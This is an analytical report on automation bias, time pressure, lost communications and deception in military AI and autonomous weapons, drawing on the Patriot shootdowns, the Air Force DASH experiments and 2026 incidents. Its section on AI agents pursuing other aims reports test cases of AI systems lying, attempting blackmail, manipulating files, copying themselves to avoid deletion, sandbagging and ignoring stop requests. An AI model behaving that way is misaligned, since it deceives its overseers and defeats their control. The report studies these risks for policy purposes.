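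That 18% error rate depends on the number of enemy targets as well as the quality of the weapon. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles instead of nine, and the Patriots had engaged them all and made the same two mistakes, only 0.2% of engagements would have been wrong. The Board thought heavy missile attacks would require largely automatic operation by crews who trusted the software, but in Iraq there were more than 4,000 friendly sorties for every enemy missile. A weapon's record in one war can therefore be a poor guide to its performance in the next, even if nobody changes the weapon.

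### Why operators trust the machine

John Hawley, who studied the Patriot at the Army Research Laboratory, blamed automation bias, which he called "unwarranted and uncritical trust in automation" (quoted in Scharre). An internal Army investigation also criticised a culture of trusting the system without question.

But the Defense Science Board found that the Army had trained the operators to trust the software. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) point out in *What is Human in Judgment?* that if an organisation instructs people in its procedures to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, the excess trust comes from a decision by senior leaders, not from a bias in the person at the console. A military can rewrite a bad procedure, but an individual bias may persist even when instructions are good.

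Experiments can help to separate the two. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, judged whether aircraft in pictures were friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person did ten more with parts of the aircraft hidden and a time limit of seven or ten seconds. In most of these rounds, they then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from a person or an AI system, whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing, and whether the advice was correct.

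In Horowitz and Kahn's study, participants changed their answers 23% of the time. When the adviser was an AI system, the estimated rate was 20% among people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25% among those with a little more, and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that knowing a little about AI makes people overconfident in it, and that they come to understand its limits as they learn more.

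However, these figures measure how often people changed their minds, not how often they trusted the machine too much. Participants got an average of only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, when guessing would have given 2.5, so they had good reason to take advice.

The 2026 study measured mistakes more directly. Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In rounds where participants could see enough to check the AI's advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer because of it in 3.9% of trials and the public did so in 9.0%. For trials in which the advice was wrong, the estimates were 8.3% and 18.2% after adjusting for skill and background. The cadets were no better at accepting correct advice, which they failed to follow in 44%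 of trials, compared with 45% for the public, though some of these people may have been confident in their first answer.

This suggests that officers can resist automation bias better than civilians, but it doesn't show that their training is the reason. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI tools were much more familiar. The cadets were also looking at pictures in a survey, with no lives at stake.

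The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, while the description made little difference to the matched civilians. Kahn and colleagues treat this as good judgement, but the descriptions were assigned at random, so the "extensively tested" advisers were wrong as often as the others. In real life it makes sense to trust a well-tested system more, so an army that exaggerates how well it has tested a weapon could most mislead the careful officers who take testing into account.

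More reliable weapons may be harder to supervise. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people make more errors of this kind when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Better software can still reduce the number of wrong attacks overall. Suppose a system proposes 100 wrong attacks and its operators catch 90, so 10 go ahead. If an improved version proposes only 10 and the operators, now more trusting, catch half, 5 go ahead. The system proposes 90% fewer wrong attacks, but the number carried out falls by only half.

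### Friendly fire in the 2026 Iran war

Three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, during the US campaign against Iran. All six crew members survived. US Central Command called it an "apparent friendly fire incident" (quoted in NDTV's *From Aircraft To Lives*) and said Kuwaiti air defences had mistakenly shot down the jets during an Iranian attack with aircraft, missiles and drones.

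Many people first suspected Kuwait's Patriots of shooting down the three US F-15Es, according to Avaz's Bosnian news report *Tri američka aviona Boeing F-15E Strike Eagle oborio je kuvajtski borbeni avion*. The *Wall Street Journal* then reported, citing people familiar with the early findings, that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot had misidentified the jets and fired three missiles at them. Newsbomb's *WSJ* notes that Reuters could not verify this. In September, Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo durante a Operação* (2026) reported that the US Congressional Research Service also counted the three jets as friendly-fire losses.

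Neither Central Command's statement nor the reported findings blame automation or rule it out. Antena 3's *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur* (2026), also citing the *Journal*'s sources, reports that Kuwaiti forces had declared the F-15s hostile when they appeared on radar. The case would resemble the loss of the Tornado if software suggested that label and the pilot relied on it, but would be an ordinary human error if a person chose it.

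Central Command is also investigating whether friendly fire brought down an F-16 that crashed into the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December, according to Political Wire's *U.S. Military Is Investigating Friendly Fire in F-16 Downing* (2026). Other reports suggested that an Iranian missile hit the jet, and nobody has officially established the cause.

### Can a careful organisation prevent these accidents?

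Some researchers think Perrow was too pessimistic. In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, of the University of California, Berkeley, began studying aircraft carriers, air traffic control and other organisations that ran dangerous technology with remarkably few accidents. According to what became known as high-reliability theory, these organisations train constantly, investigate small errors before they become large ones, and have people check each other's work. They also let whoever is closest to a problem act on it. On an aircraft carrier, even a junior sailor who sees a hazard on the deck can halt flight operations.

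A military example is the US Navy's Aegis system, which defends warships against aircraft and missiles and, like the Patriot, can fire automatically. In his 2018 book *Army of None*, Scharre describes how Aegis crews set the rules for automatic firing themselves, adapt them to the mission and rehearse with them. The crews therefore know what the system will do in each mode, which the Patriot operator on 2 April apparently did not. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) uses Army and Navy air-defence incidents as one of three case studies and concludes that organisations can reduce automation bias through training, design and procedures.

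The Patriot's later history also gives some support to this view. The Board recommended giving operators more control, and the U.S. Army improved the system's communications and the software that identifies aircraft. Scharre wrote in 2016 that the Army had corrected the problems behind the shootdowns, but it did so only after three people had died.

Aegis crews have made terrible mistakes as well. When the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, Aegis had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, according to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Their mistake was the opposite of automation bias, so teaching crews to distrust the machine would not have helped. In December 2024 another Aegis cruiser, the USS Gettysburg, shot down an American F/A-18F over the Red Sea, as Avaz recalls. Aegis crews have seldom fired in combat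 for most of the system's history, so a short list of accidents is weak evidence of how reliable they are.

High reliability also depends on conditions that autonomous weapons often lack. An aircraft carrier's crew launches and lands planes constantly, and sees the result each time. They can usually stop when something looks wrong, and no enemy is trying to make the deck equipment malfunction. The people who use an autonomous weapon can work just as carefully before launch, by checking software updates, rehearsing with the weapon and reporting near misses. But once a fully autonomous weapon is launched, nobody can notice a small error and correct it.

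The approach probably works best for a small number of expensive systems, such as ships and air-defence batteries, with permanent, specialised crews. It would be much harder to apply to thousands of cheap drones in a long war, when many operators are new and developers may change the software every few weeks. For those weapons, limits on ammunition, time and area are better protection, because they work even if the organisation makes mistakes.

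### AI agents that pursue other aims

The accidents described so far involved equipment failures or human mistakes, not machines pursuing their own aims. General-purpose AI agents, which can plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, may create a different problem. In a March 2026 CNAS publication, Scharre warned that such a system might secretly work against its user or developer to pursue its own goals. He notes that AI systems in tests have lied to users, tried to blackmail them, deleted and manipulated files, and secretly tried to copy themselves to avoid deletion. Outside the laboratory, an agent rapidly deleted the emails of a safety researcher at Meta and ignored her requests to stop, though this could have been a simple malfunction.

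Scharre compares a scheming AI system to an insider threat, a member of an organisation who secretly works against it. The comparison is helpful because ordinary testing relies on a weapon behaving the same way whether or not anyone is watching. Some AI systems have deliberately done badly on tests, which Scharre calls sandbagging. A system that can hide an ability might also hide a tendency to misbehave, and more tests of the same kind would not necessarily reveal it.

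This risk is hard to estimate for weapons. Scharre gives no figures for how often AI systems behave this way, and behaviour in a test may not carry over to military use. A seeker that only matches radar signals doesn't pose this risk, because it cannot form plans. The risk becomes relevant if militaries let general-purpose agents choose targets or direct other weapons, and American targeting doctrine already anticipates AI that initiates actions while people monitor it. If the agent also writes the reports those people read, they will need another source of information to detect false ones.

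## Speed against human oversight

Even a well-trained operator who is suspicious of the software needs time to stop a wrong attack. They have to notice that something is happening, understand it, decide what to do and transmit the order. If these steps take longer than the time available, nobody can oversee the attack while it happens, and people have to make their decisions beforehand.

### Adding up the seconds

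A missile flying at 300 metres a second will hit a ship about 83 seconds after the ship's radar detects it 25 kilometres away. If the crew need 5 seconds to notice the alert, 15 to understand it, 10 to decide and 2 to transmit the order, they will use 32 seconds, which seems to leave plenty of time.

But the ship's interceptor also needs time to fly. If the captain wants to hit the missile at least 10 kilometres away, an interceptor flying at 600 metres a second takes about 17 seconds to get there. The missile reaches the same point 50 seconds after detection, so the crew have 33 seconds to launch, one more than they need.

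A missile three times as fast covers those 15 kilometres in 17 seconds, the same time the interceptor needs to reach it. The ship can therefore hit the missile 10 kilometres out only if it fires at the moment of detection. That leaves the crew no time to act, so software has to launch the interceptor.

There are ways to give the crew more time to approve an interception without automating the decision. If the captain accepted an interception 5 kilometres away, the crew would have 14 seconds, though the ship would be less likely to get a second shot if the first one missed. If an aircraft overhead detected the fast missile at 100 kilometres, they would have 83 seconds. When a navy says it has no time for human approval, the reason may therefore be that it has not bought better sensors.

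### More alerts than operators

Crews may also have to deal with several alerts at once. If three alerts arrive each minute and each takes 30 seconds to review, a single operator can review only two and falls behind by one every minute. After ten minutes, ten alerts are waiting, and a new one waits five minutes before anyone looks at it.

Two operators can keep up on average, but alerts don't arrive evenly. If they arrive at random and some take longer to check than others, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about 39 seconds, which is more than the ship's crew had. With three operators, the average wait falls to about 5 seconds. A headquarters with two operators would therefore often be late, even though each would be idle a quarter of the time.

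Averages are of little use in a saturation attack, when an enemy fires many missiles together to overwhelm the defence. If 12 missiles arrive at once and the crew have 33 seconds to respond, an operator who needs 30 seconds to check each missile can check only one. The operator could approve all 12 interceptions with one decision, but if the software had mistaken a formation of friendly aircraft for missiles, that decision would authorise 12 attacks on friendly aircraft.

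According to Scharre, saturation attacks had led more than 30 countries to acquire air, rocket and missile defences with supervised modes by 2016, in which the weapon fires unless a person stops it. He thinks these defences are clearly valuable, but notes that militaries use them only to protect bases and vehicles with people in them. The weapons attack objects rather than people, and their crews can physically disable them if the software goes wrong.

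### What the person is there to do

Whether a hurried check is worth having depends on what the person contributes. Scharre separates three roles:

- The essential operator does something the weapon needs in order to work, such as steering it.
- The moral agent judges whether the attack is right, for example whether destroying the target is worth the danger to people nearby.
- The fail-safe stops or changes the attack if the weapon malfunctions or the situation is not what anyone expected.

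One American airman performed all three roles on 17 April 1999, during the air campaign over Kosovo. His F-15E had launched a guided weapon at coordinates where headquarters expected a Serbian radar, and he was steering the weapon using a camera in its nose. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture became clearer and seemed to show a church steeple. With three seconds left, he steered the weapon into an empty field. The recording later showed an Orthodox church and nothing that anyone could positively identify as a radar.

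He had only nine seconds, but he was already watching the picture and knew what he was looking for. Someone who had to turn from another screen, or work out which of 20 weapons the picture came from, might have needed all nine seconds just to understand it.

Essential operator is the easiest human role for machines to take over, and they often perform it better. Nobody needs to steer a satellite-guided bomb, but a crew that could see the target just before impact and abort the attack would still act as moral agents and fail-safes. Scharre compares this with modern airliners, which largely fly themselves while the pilots stand by in case the automation fails.

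Having less time affects the other two roles differently. People can make some moral judgements in advance. Before a ship enters a busy strait, its captain can decide what the ship may shoot at and how much risk to airliners is acceptable. A person acting as a fail-safe cannot do that job in advance, because it consists of catching what nobody foresaw. With only seconds left, that person may be able to answer one simple question, and with no time left, they can only prevent the next attack.

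People who fail to stop a weapon's first mistaken attack can still save many lives by stopping the next one. People failed to prevent either of the Patriot shootdowns in Iraq in 2003, but Scharre notes that they quickly regained control and halted the system. The day after the first shootdown, another Patriot battery locked onto an American F-16, whose pilot fired at the battery and destroyed its radar without killing anyone. Scharre thinks that a fully autonomous Patriot could have shot down far more friendly aircraft.

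### A quick check of incoming rockets

The American counter-rocket, artillery and mortar system (C-RAM) shows how a fast human check can work. Its radars automatically identify and track rounds heading for a base, and its software marks a zone around each friendly aircraft where the weapon must not fire. In theory C-RAM could safely do the rest by itself, but it waits for an operator to confirm that the target is a rocket or mortar round and that no friendly aircraft is in the way. The operator then presses a button, and the system aims and fires.

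Dividing the work between software and a human operator is sensible, because software can track aircraft more precisely than a person can, while the operator may recognise a situation that the designers did not foresee. Few people would hesitate to shoot down a mortar round about to hit a barracks, so the operator makes little moral judgement and mainly has to answer a factual question, which can be done quickly.

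However, this check depends on the operator's information. If the screen shows only the software's classification, as seems to have happened with the Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado, requiring the operator to press a button adds delay but little safety. Scharre warns that without training and a culture of active participation, a person is in the loop "in name only". His description of the C-RAM operator's job comes from someone who did it, so it is good evidence of how the system works but not of how often operators catch its mistakes.

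### What Petrov added

A person who has minutes instead of seconds can consider whether an alarm makes sense. On 26 September 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a command centre for satellites designed to detect American missile launches. The system reported one launch and then four more. A missile from the United States would have taken about half an hour to arrive, so Petrov had a few minutes to decide what to tell his superiors.

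Petrov reported a false alarm, and he was right. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the alert. He later told the *Washington Post* that he had a funny feeling in his gut. He also thought that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and ground radars had not detected any.

Petrov could not analyse the satellite data better than the computer, but he knew things about how wars start that were not in the data, and he compared the alarm with a second source. Scharre writes that an autonomous system in his place would have done "whatever it was programmed to do." Engineers could have written a rule to disregard attacks by five missiles or fewer, but somebody would have had to think of it beforehand, and an enemy who discovered the rule could have exploited it by launching five missiles.

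We remember Petrov partly because he was right. The crew of the USS Vincennes also had a few minutes to decide in 1988, and they rejected a correct identification and shot down an airliner. Petrov was also in a safer position, because he could only report to his superiors, not launch anything himself. His case is a good reason to give people time and independent sources, but it does little to show that they should trust gut feelings over computers.

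### People and machines together

Scharre thinks militaries can combine people and machines rather than choose between them, and he uses chess as a model. After losing to the computer Deep Blue in 1997, the world champion Garry Kasparov promoted a form of chess in which each player has a computer's help. The computer looks for blunders and opportunities, and the person manages the strategy. Scharre wrote in 2016 that such teams played better than either people or computers alone.

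But he adds that in fast games, with 30 to 60 seconds a move, the person added nothing and could introduce errors. He expected the same to happen in slower and slower games as computers improved, until people added nothing however long they had. If the comparison is right, human-machine teaming will be useful only for a while.

One advantage people have over software in war is that they can better use context from outside the system, as Petrov did. Such context doesn't affect the best move in chess, where the rules are fixed and both players see the whole board. People's advantage will shrink as software learns to use more of this context, but it will probably last longest in strange situations, which are also the hardest to practise for.

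### The Air Force's planning experiments

In 2025 the US Air Force tested human-machine teaming on simulated battles in three two-week experiments in Las Vegas, each called a Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Several companies and a military team wrote software to help battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight.

*Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) describes the first experiment. American and Canadian battle managers had to work out which actions were possible, permissible and desirable towards something they had found, such as attacking, rescuing or resupplying it. They worked through one scenario without the software and then a similar one with it.

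The second experiment tested choosing the best available weapon for a known target, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) describes the third, in which American, Canadian and British personnel wrote whole plans, for example to strike a distant target or move aircraft to another base. The table combines these official accounts with DASH 2 figures from Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team running the experiments, reported in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025).

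| Experiment | People alone | With software | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1 | Served as the baseline | Average decision time fell to about a seventh, with three times as many valid options | Software made errors about as often as people |
| DASH 2 | Three plans in about 16 minutes | Ten plans in about 8 seconds | Officially on par with people, but some plans would not work |
| DASH 3 | About 19 minutes | Under a minute | 97% of the best tool's plans were viable, compared with 48% of people's |

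The speed gains are probably too large to be explained by flaws in the study design alone. In DASH 1, for instance, everyone practised without the software before using it. That could make the software look somewhat better than it was, but practice alone is unlikely to make people seven times as fast.

The figures for quality are less convincing. Claude said that the plans from DASH 2 weren't necessarily all viable, and that their errors were subtle. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* gives his example of a plan to use infrared-guided weapons in cloudy weather. People write bad plans too, so this is consistent with the official finding that the software was as accurate as they were. But somebody still has to check the plans, and the wrong choice of sensor is harder to spot than an obvious error such as sending tanks on an air mission.

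People have more trouble checking software's solutions when it generates so many. Two companies in DASH 2 each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, according to the U.S. Department of War. At 30 seconds a solution, one person would need more than 50 hours to check one company's solutions. The software could show only its top three solutions to each problem, but then the person would depend on its ranking. In one case, only 70% of a program's recommendations were valid, although the department said that a single adjustment would have raised this above 90%.

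The DASH 3 experiment, in which software appeared to outperform people in quality as well as speed, favoured the software by comparing the best tool with people's typical performance. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the team behind the experiment, told Breaking Defense (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*, 2026) that the organisers had deliberately put the human planners under stress and given them problems outside their normal training. One planner was an airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents to read beforehand, and people forgot or misremembered parts of them.

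The company with the best tool, by contrast, had reorganised all the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance so that its software could use them. A staff in a real war might not have time for this. The simulation also could not fully include weather, so people introduced its effects by hand, for instance by announcing that an airfield had closed. The 97% is therefore little evidence of whether the developers had fixed the trouble their software had with weather in DASH 2.

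Ohlund said none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use. He also said generating plans is only one of 13 steps in producing an order that forces can carry out. If each step took 19 minutes, the process would take a little over four hours, and cutting one step to a minute would save only about 7% of that time. Automating the other steps would save far more, but it would also remove more of the points where people might notice a mistake.

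In May 2026 the Air Force combined tools from all three experiments in a larger one called MASH. Space Force members also took part, and four allied countries observed, according to EIN Presswire's *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint to Ensure Mission*. Host (2026) reports in *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment* that Ohlund said early results again showed much faster decisions, but that analysis was continuing. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* reports that researchers in a later DASH collected data on the operators' workload. This matters because software that saves planning time could still exhaust the people who have to check its plans.

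All of these results come from the service that runs the programme. They are good evidence that software can suggest plans quickly, but an independent team would need the scenarios and the rejected plans to judge how good the suggestions were.

### Approving what nobody can examine

The DASH tools are decision-support systems, which recommend an action and leave a person to approve it. But an officer who has to approve 80 targets in an hour has 45 seconds for each. That is enough time to check that a building's coordinates match its name, but not to find out whether the building has become a clinic since the last photograph. Critics at a hearing in Washington in September 2026 warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

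More time doesn't help if the reviewer has the same bad information as the software. During the 2026 war with Iran, a strike hit an elementary school beside a Revolutionary Guard naval base in Minab and killed an estimated 120 children, according to NDTV. The Global Security Review commentary *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle* argues that outdated intelligence was a likelier cause than AI, and says that people had validated the strike with satellite images and intelligence reviews. Its explanation of the cause is conjecture, but if it is right, the human review failed because nobody had current information about the site.

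Software could help with that problem. NDTV reports that several targeting experts hope automated checks against public sources such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for a person to examine. These checks would use the machine's speed to give people a reason to stop, and they would work best if they used different data from the system that proposed the target.

Major General Luke Cropsey, who runs the Air Force's command-and-control programmes, favours giving AI narrow tasks. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, he told a conference that people can check the results of such tasks because they have a fairly good idea of what those results should look like. A battle manager can see that an infrared-guided weapon is a bad choice under cloud, but would find it much harder to judge a plan that combines bombers, tankers, jamming and a cyber attack, even though commanders would most like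 help with such plans.

*Beyond Targeting*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends learning from real operations by putting these systems in command centres, where users can gain experience and give engineers feedback. A military that does this could also insert known bad recommendations during exercises. If its officers approved nearly all of them, it would know that the approval step was a formality.

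### The 2026 targeting doctrine

According to a Bloomberg report republished by NDTV, the American targeting doctrine revised in April 2026 predicts a shift towards AI that initiates actions while people monitor it and approve less. It also predicts that AI will shorten the "sensor to shooter cycle" and "increase the tempo of operations".

The doctrine also warns the military against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and an appendix says that automation does not replace human thinking. The doctrine calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on AI-enhanced decisions but does not supply them. Its new material on reducing civilian harm may affect practice sooner than its predictions about AI. The U.S. *Air Force Doctrine Quarterly Newsletter* (2026) announced that the Air Force's own targeting publication had incorporated changes from the joint doctrine and added requirements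 on civilian harm.

When Bloomberg asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official said that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. This doesn't strictly contradict the doctrine, because the official was describing the present and the doctrine is about the future. Both are vaguely worded, however. Software that "initiates actions" might point a camera at a suspicious truck or fire a missile at it. A "critical operational decision" could mean the decision to make any attack, or only the decision to begin a campaign.

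A clearer test of human oversight is whether the machine fires if the person does nothing. If it does, the person has only a veto, which is useless when there isn't enough time to use it.

### Who sets the pace

People who regard speed as a necessity are right when a fast missile is already on its way, because its arrival sets the deadline and a late decision leaves the target undefended. Scharre accepts that enemy autonomous weapons could create more situations like this. He also points out that a person only has to authorise a modern missile's target, not steer it, so keeping a person in the loop may add little delay in many other cases.

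In other cases the attacker sets its own deadline. A commander who gives an officer 45 seconds to approve an attack on a bridge has chosen to hurry, because the bridge will still be there tomorrow. Gary Corn, a former deputy legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told CNN in a report carried by ABC 17 News that the issue is how fast you choose to, or "can afford not to", run with scissors. He described the current American approach as a sprint.

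A mobile missile launcher falls between the two. If it stays in the open for ten minutes and a weapon takes six minutes to reach it, the commander has four minutes to plan the strike, but planners need 19. Software that writes a plan in one minute leaves three for somebody to check it. Faster planning can therefore make human oversight possible where it was not before, if commanders use the time they save to check plans. Oversight gets worse if they use it to attack more targets, and the doctrine's prediction of a higher tempo suggests that many will.

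An army may also have to act quickly because its enemy does, and the enemy may be acting quickly for the same reason. Neither can safely slow down alone, even if both would prefer to, so automated forces on opposing sides can drive each other towards escalation.

A third position, which Scharre comes close to, is to delegate decisions to machines only for defence. He thinks supervised defensive weapons are clearly valuable, but doubts that militaries need fully autonomous weapons that attack targets they come across. He is particularly sceptical of autonomous weapons that attack people. A missile can arrive at several times the speed of sound, but soldiers attack on foot, so the defender loses very little by waiting for a person's approval.

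This is a reasonable starting point, because defenders usually have less choice about when to act and often fire at uncrewed targets. But a defensive weapon isn't necessarily safe. The Patriot was defending troops when it shot down two friendly aircraft. Militaries can also apply the label too broadly. If a navy sends an armed drone to patrol just off an enemy's coast and the drone fires at a radar that is only tracking it, the navy could still call that self-defence.

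## Weapons cut off from their commander or deceived by the enemy

A commander who is willing to wait for human approval still needs a working link to the weapon, and the enemy will try to cut it, usually by jamming, which means transmitting radio noise so that a drone cannot pick out its operator's signal. Jamming makes remotely controlled drones ineffective, which Monocle's *Balancing ethics and efficiency* describes as a strong incentive for Ukrainian forces to make theirs more autonomous. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that autonomous navigation makes drone strikes three to four times as likely to succeed. Even without jamming, radio works badly in some places, such as underwater.

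Jamming also stops people from correcting the weapon. Defense One's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash* points out that a software kill switch works only if the link is up and the weapon still responds to commands. Jamming is worse than an ordinary radio fault because it can cut off every drone in an area at once. The enemy will also probably jam the drones during an attack, when their orders go out of date fastest because the situation is changing so quickly.

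*Chasing True AI Autonomy* (Goncharuk, 2025) argues that the United States and its allies should rapidly build systems that can perceive, decide and act without satellite navigation, outside data or human supervision, because Russia and China are already moving that way. The paper is right that a drone that needs constant contact is a poor investment against an enemy who jams. But software can guide a drone through a jammed area and keep it on an approved target without choosing what to attack. A military needs to let software choose targets only if it also wants the drone to find new ones. Drones can also resist jamming without autonomy. Both sides in Ukraine fly drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind them. Radio jamming cannot affect the cable, but the cable limits the drone's range and can snag or break.

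American policy gives commanders little guidance on weapons that are cut off or deceived. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but *The Principles of Mission Command Applied to Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Michael, 2020) notes that the policy does not clearly define this phrase, and that its meaning becomes even less clear when an enemy is degrading communications.

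### What the weapon does when the link fails

A weapon's lost-link behaviour is what its designers have programmed it to do when it can no longer communicate with its operators. They have five main options:

| Behaviour | Military cost | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Return to base | The mission ends, so the enemy can defeat the drone just by jamming it | It may lead the enemy to its base, or surprise friendly air defences on the way |
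| Wait for the link to come back | It burns fuel and is easy to shoot down | It may run out of fuel and crash on whatever is below |
| Self-destruct | The army loses the weapon, even if the jamming lasted only a minute | The explosion or debris may hurt people nearby |
| Continue against an approved target | Very little, because the attack goes ahead | The target's surroundings may have changed since a person approved it |
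| Continue searching | None at first | It may attack things that no person has considered, using criteria that are out of date |

Designers can combine these responses to a lost signal. A drone might circle for three minutes in case the interruption is brief, fly back to where it last had a signal, and then go home. A loitering munition that cannot land has fewer options, because ending its mission means crashing or exploding somewhere.

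Commanders hand over the most control when a weapon keeps searching for targets after losing contact. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, as first issued in 2012, limited what semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles could do if they lost contact. They could attack targets an operator had already selected but could not select new ones.

This line is easy to keep when links rarely fail. Suppose an army sends out 100 drones a day, and the enemy jams 60 of them. If jammed drones return home, the army loses more than half of its attacks. It will be under great pressure to let them continue, which may only require changing a software setting. Whoever changes that setting is in effect deciding that the drones may choose targets alone.

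### When the orders go out of date

Suppose a brigade launches an armed drone at 14:00 to search an area east of a river for enemy tanks. The drone can fly for three hours, and if it loses contact, it continues searching. It loses contact at 14:10. Any of three things might then happen:

- At 14:45, friendly tanks cross the river, well ahead of schedule.
- At 15:15, families fleeing a nearby town arrive on tractors and trucks.
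- At 16:00, a ceasefire begins, which the two governments announced at 15:00.

The drone doesn't know about any of them. Whether it does harm depends on limits that the brigade set before launch.

| Limit | Friendly tanks | Civilians | Ceasefire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack only tanks | Helps if the software can tell the two sides' tanks apart | Helps if it recognises tractors, but not if the families stop beside an enemy tank | No help |
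| Stay east of the river | No help once they cross | No help | No help |
| Stop attacking one hour after launch | Too late | Prevents harm | Prevents harm |
| Stop attacking 20 minutes after losing contact | Prevents harm | Prevents harm | Prevents harm |

Better recognition software would not make the weapon observe the ceasefire, because it would still identify enemy tanks as targets after 16:00. It might not help the civilians much either, since a road full of refugees may be unlike anything in the software's training data. A time limit would work without better recognition, as long as the weapon had a working clock.

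The boundary at the river fails because the friendly tanks cross it. The brigade cannot correct the drone, but it may still be able to radio the tank crews and tell them to wait until the drone's time limit expires.

If every weapon stops attacking within an hour of its last contact, and governments always announce ceasefires at least an hour ahead, any weapon already cut off at the announcement will have stopped attacking by the time the ceasefire begins. Operators can tell the weapons still in contact about the ceasefire. These rules don't protect civilians, because refugees can arrive without notice.

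The 20-minute limit makes the drone much less useful in this case, because it may attack during only half an hour of a three-hour flight. The brigade could recover some of that usefulness by letting the drone keep watching and recording after its permission to attack expires, and by renewing the permission if contact returns.

### Hacked, fooled or outguessed

An enemy can also try to make a weapon behave in a way that suits them. There are broadly three methods, which call for different defences:

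- Hacking changes the weapon's software, its stored target descriptions or its orders. Encryption, and careful checks on who is sending an order or an update, make it harder.
- False sensor data leaves the software alone and changes what it detects, for instance with decoys or fake navigation signals. Comparing different sensors helps, because a wooden tank may look right to a camera but lack a warm engine.
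- An enemy who exploits predictable behaviour doesn't need to alter or fake anything. If they learn that a drone never fires near hospitals, they can park missile launchers beside one.

Lost-link behaviour is particularly easy to exploit because the enemy can choose when to trigger it. For example, if drones return home whenever they lose contact, the enemy can turn them back by jamming their communications.

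An enemy can also combine these methods. In December 2011 Iran displayed an American RQ-170 surveillance drone that had come down there nearly intact. An Iranian engineer told the *Christian Science Monitor* that Iran had jammed the drone's link, which put it on autopilot, and then sent it false satellite-navigation signals so that it landed in Iran as if it were at its home base. American officials blamed a malfunction, and the engineer's account remains unconfirmed.

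Fooling a sensor may take little equipment. In his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*, Scharre recounts a test in which engineers spent six days teaching a detection system to recognise US Marines walking around. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach it undetected, and all succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed as a fir tree. An enemy who makes friendly troops or a bus look like a target is a greater danger to control of a weapon than one who avoids detection, as these Marines did.

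Experts disagree about whether AI favours the side that hides or the side that searches. In *Military Deception* (2019), Geist and Blumenthal thought technologies of misdirection were winning. The Australian Department of Defence's *Fighting Artificial Intelligence Battles* (2021) rated AI better and much faster than people at finding hidden things, but easy to fool. CSIS, writing about Ukraine, says AI software can see through decoys and camouflage that deceive the human eye, but developers have to keep updating it as the enemy adapts. All three could be right at different moments in a war. A weapon cut off from its developers doesn't get these updates, so it probably becomes easier to deceive over time.

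No defence works completely against an enemy who studies how a weapon behaves. A military could vary the weapon's behaviour, but its own commanders would then also find it harder to predict. It is safest to vary things that don't affect who gets hurt, such as the route home, and to keep the rules for attacking fixed.

### Taking over a weapon

Defense One argues that autonomous weapons are easier for a cyber attacker to take over than piloted aircraft. An attacker might ground a modern fighter but would struggle to take control of it with a pilot in the cockpit. To use a remotely piloted drone, they would have to replicate its controls. With an autonomous weapon, they would only need to change its high-level instructions, which the weapon would then carry out on its own.

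An enemy who disables a crewed fighter deprives the air force of one aircraft, but an enemy who takes over an autonomous drone can also use it to attack the air force. If 20 drones receive their target list from the same source, a single false list could turn all of them against their owner. The enemy could also send a stolen drone to attack a neutral country, which might blame the drone's owner.

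Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* argues that the vulnerabilities of military AI differ from existing cyber risks in their consequences, not fundamentally in kind. This applies well to forged orders, which are not new. A pilot ordered to bomb her own base would probably check with someone first, but an autonomous weapon might not.

A weapon that accepts no messages after launch is hard to take over by radio, but nobody can recall it. One possible compromise is to accept only one message in flight, an order to stop. An enemy who forged that order could stop the weapon but not redirect it. Jamming would still block the order, so the weapon would also need a time limit.

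### What people infer from an order

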